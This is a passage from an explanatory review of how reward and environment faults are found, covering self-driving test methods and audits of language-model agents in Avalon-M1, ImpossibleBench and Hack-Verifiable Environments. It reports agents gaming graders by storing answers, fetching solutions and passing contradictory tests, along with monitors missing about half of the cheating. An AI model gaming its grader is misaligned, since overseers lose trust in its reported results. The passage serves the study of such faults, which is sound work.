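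The largest speed-ups came from two physical test tracks, where a real car running open-source driving software drove among virtual cars. Testing in ordinary traffic would have taken an estimated 25 million tests at one track and 21 million at the other to reach the same precision that adversarial traffic reached in 156 and 117. These counts exclude the work of training the adversarial traffic, but developers can reuse it. In simulation, it made testing a second driving system about 1,000 times faster without further training.

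The weighted tests show how often a car will fail in ordinary use, so this method removes one advantage of passive data collection. However, it requires the probability of each situation in ordinary traffic, and it must give every situation that could cause a crash some chance of appearing. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so their estimates don't cover crashes caused by fog. He and Dragan's generator doesn't include these probabilities, so their method can't weight its edge cases this way.

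### From a crash to a flaw in the reward

A program needs only a rule for recognising crashes to find them. Feng and colleagues define a crash as contact with any object that causes death, injury or property damage, and a simulator can check for this without information about what the designer wants. A car trained on a flawed reward can pass such a test, because it may brake harshly or block a junction without ever hitting anything.

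A crash also doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. If the test car hits a vehicle that cut in, its sensors may have missed the vehicle, its planner may have failed to find a safe manoeuvre, or its reward may have penalised hard braking more than a collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a test that can distinguish the last explanation from the other two. The designer changes the failed drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then calculates the reward for both versions. The reward probably encouraged the bad behaviour if the original drive scores higher, but the designer should check the sensors or the planner if the corrected drive does.

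*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* looked for such faults without running any agents. It reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and could calculate scores for nine of the rewards. For each one, it compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher score.

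They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked under each reward. Suppose that staying parked earns 0, a completed trip earns 10 and a crash earns −90. Nine completed trips make up for one crash, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. The researchers converted the nine real rewards into kilometres per crash in this way. Even under the most cautious reward, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, and the researchers exempt it from real-world standards.

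Some designers may have kept the crash penalty low on purpose, because a car penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. The researchers reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

Besides these wrong weights, the review found spurious features. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving that usually accompany good results, rather than the results themselves. For example, one reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

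These checks took only arithmetic and a few imagined drives, so they are worth doing before any search through environments, though someone has to think of the right drives to compare. The researchers saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the trained cars, and suspect that the original designers had already caught those by trial and error. If so, inspecting the rewards revealed faults that the designers had missed when watching the cars. The sample covers only research rewards published by early 2021, so it doesn't show what commercial developers use.

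### Generated road scenes

Like the adversarial traffic, He and Dragan's program can only rearrange cars and obstacles. Developers now also use learned world models, as ReQueST did, to generate what a car's sensors would record. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one that produces camera images together with readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, a tropical street covered in snow, and a reckless driver leaving the road.

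The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of video. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that this training lets it generate things Waymo's own cars have never encountered, such as an elephant. Engineers can also change how the car drives in a scene and see what would have happened. This comes close to meeting the needs of the test for a flawed reward, which compares a bad drive with a slightly altered one.

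Such a generator greatly widens the range of environments a program could propose, which eases one of the main limits of He and Dragan's method. It could show a designer an elephant even if no feature records animals. But the published scenes are only examples of what the model can generate, and they don't show how many faults it has exposed. It is also hard to weight such events by how often they really happen, because nobody has good data on how often a car meets an elephant. And if the model has learned the wrong physics for floodwater, a car that handles the simulated flood may still fail in a real one.

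### Faults that surfaced during a training run

Language-model agents now learn from large collections of tasks, each with its own grader. Developers usually count the grader, which supplies the reward, as part of the environment, so fixing an "environment" often means fixing a proxy reward.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of such fixes in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine agents on 147 of these packages, covering software, science, finance, games and other work. They audited the packages before training and then, every one to three days during the run, audited between 10,000 and 100,000 of the agents' sessions. By the end they had made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories, each holding one of these packages.

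In each audit, programs searched for sessions that broke general rules, such as producing more than one final result, for commands or outputs associated with known shortcuts, and for scores that came up suspiciously often. The team also reconstructed the work behind the three highest-scoring sessions in each package and checked what it did. This last check needs no list of known faults, because it starts from the behaviour that the proxy reward scores highest.

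The table gives the main categories of fault that these audits found. One package can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Packages fixed |
|---|---|
| The system revealed reference answers or grading details to the agent | 60 |
| A technical failure ended the session | 49 |
| The grader made mistakes, or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Existing software did work that the agent was meant to do | 15 |
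| The agent could recover a solution from the task's materials | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as passive play | 11 |
| The agent submitted stored answers instead of a working program | 2 |

Zarov and colleagues note that many of these categories were first found in the agents' sessions rather than in code review. They don't record which ones, and some packages joined the run late, so the table is only an approximate list of what the earlier audits missed. Individual cases are more informative. Some tasks asked agents to build a program from scratch, but the grader measured only whether the program worked and ignored who had done the work. A safeguard meant to stop agents from passing the work to existing software had silently failed to start. A reviewer reading the code would have seen the safeguard and had no reason to suspect that it wasn't running.

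Other faults came from wrong weights in the reward. In one task, most test cases had the same correct outcome, so an agent could get 75% of the best honest score by always giving that outcome. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. A designer could have found this fault before training by grading a program that always gives the same answer. Zarov and colleagues now recommend such tests and say that empty, constant and do-nothing answers should all score about zero.

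After a fault was fixed, the problem often reappeared in another form. The team removed the solutions from one package's files, but a later audit found that they had been fetched from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In effect, the revised reward had its own edge cases, as He and Dragan assume it will in their loop.

One case shows that generated variations help only if they are more than superficial. A grader tested each submission on altered copies of the known test cases to catch agents that had stored the answers. The copies were altered only superficially, so one agent's stored answers still matched all 518. That agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Deeper alterations made the stored answers fail 98.6% of the time. The team considers newly generated cases the complete solution.

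Training in this run kept pushing the agents towards whatever the graders overrated, so the agents exposed faults that random behaviour might never have revealed. The run was therefore more than passive data collection, even though the developers did not choose tasks on which candidate rewards disagreed. By the time anyone noticed the faulty rewards, however, the model had already learned from them. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learn to exploit graders can also become misaligned in broader ways, including sabotage.

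### Faults that nobody counts

The 305 fixes in the Avalon-M1 run show that one round of auditing before launch was not enough. It is unclear whether a search for disagreement would have found the faults earlier, or at all, because nobody trained a second copy for comparison after spending the same effort on generated tests.

Developers also choose what to disclose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, 16 of them previously undocumented. According to the paper, such stories mostly circulate informally among researchers. A collection like this shows that surprises are common, but it can't provide a failure rate, because researchers remember the striking cases and nobody records how many systems behaved as expected.

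Developers could estimate how many faults their audits missed by using a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one audit finds 60 faults, an independent one finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The audits found 80 different faults between them, so an estimated 20 or so remain undiscovered. Two audits by the same team tend to overlook the same faults, which makes the estimate too low.

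### Tests with a planted conflict

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately plants faults in two collections of programming tasks, so the number of faults is known. Normally, an agent passes a task if its program passes a set of automatic tests. The researchers altered some of the tests to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents that the instructions came first. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so every pass shows that the agent put the tests ahead of the instructions.

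The altered task is a deliberate edge case because it separates following the instructions from satisfying the grader. The two normally lead to the same result, just as size and redness coincide in the example of the boxes.

The leading models of mid-2025 often satisfied the grader even when its tests were faulty. On realistic multi-file tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of those in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more on the realistic tasks, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

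The cheating rate depended heavily on the circumstances. On the short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the realistic tasks, allowing agents to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. The harm done by a flaw in a grader may therefore vary greatly with the agent and its instructions.

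Since every pass is a known violation, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how many violations an auditor misses, which field reports can't be used to measure. Language models that read the agents' work caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the realistic ones. These results suggest that an audit relying on such monitors could miss around half of the cheating in complex work, even with the full record of what the agent did.

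In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) extended the idea beyond programming. They added shortcuts to 21 text games, including word puzzles, auctions and negotiations, along with a program that detects when an agent takes one. Each of 12 models played every game in five series of three rounds. On average, the models took a shortcut in 17.2% of the series, with individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%.

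Average rates differed even more between kinds of shortcut, from 3.8% to 34.8%, and a model that avoided one kind might readily take another. In separate experiments with up to five of the models, most took more shortcuts as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced their use but did not end it. When a model had a memory of earlier rounds, it often began by playing honestly, but after taking one shortcut it almost always took another. A short test on easy tasks could therefore miss the behaviour. Even five series without a shortcut in one game are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

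The detector identifies exactly what an agent did, but not why. An agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a planted bug without understanding it, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always distinguish such cases from deliberate cheating. The method also assumes that the original game has no bugs. It measures how agents respond to faults that a researcher has already thought of, but the designer of a new reward needs to find unforeseen ones.
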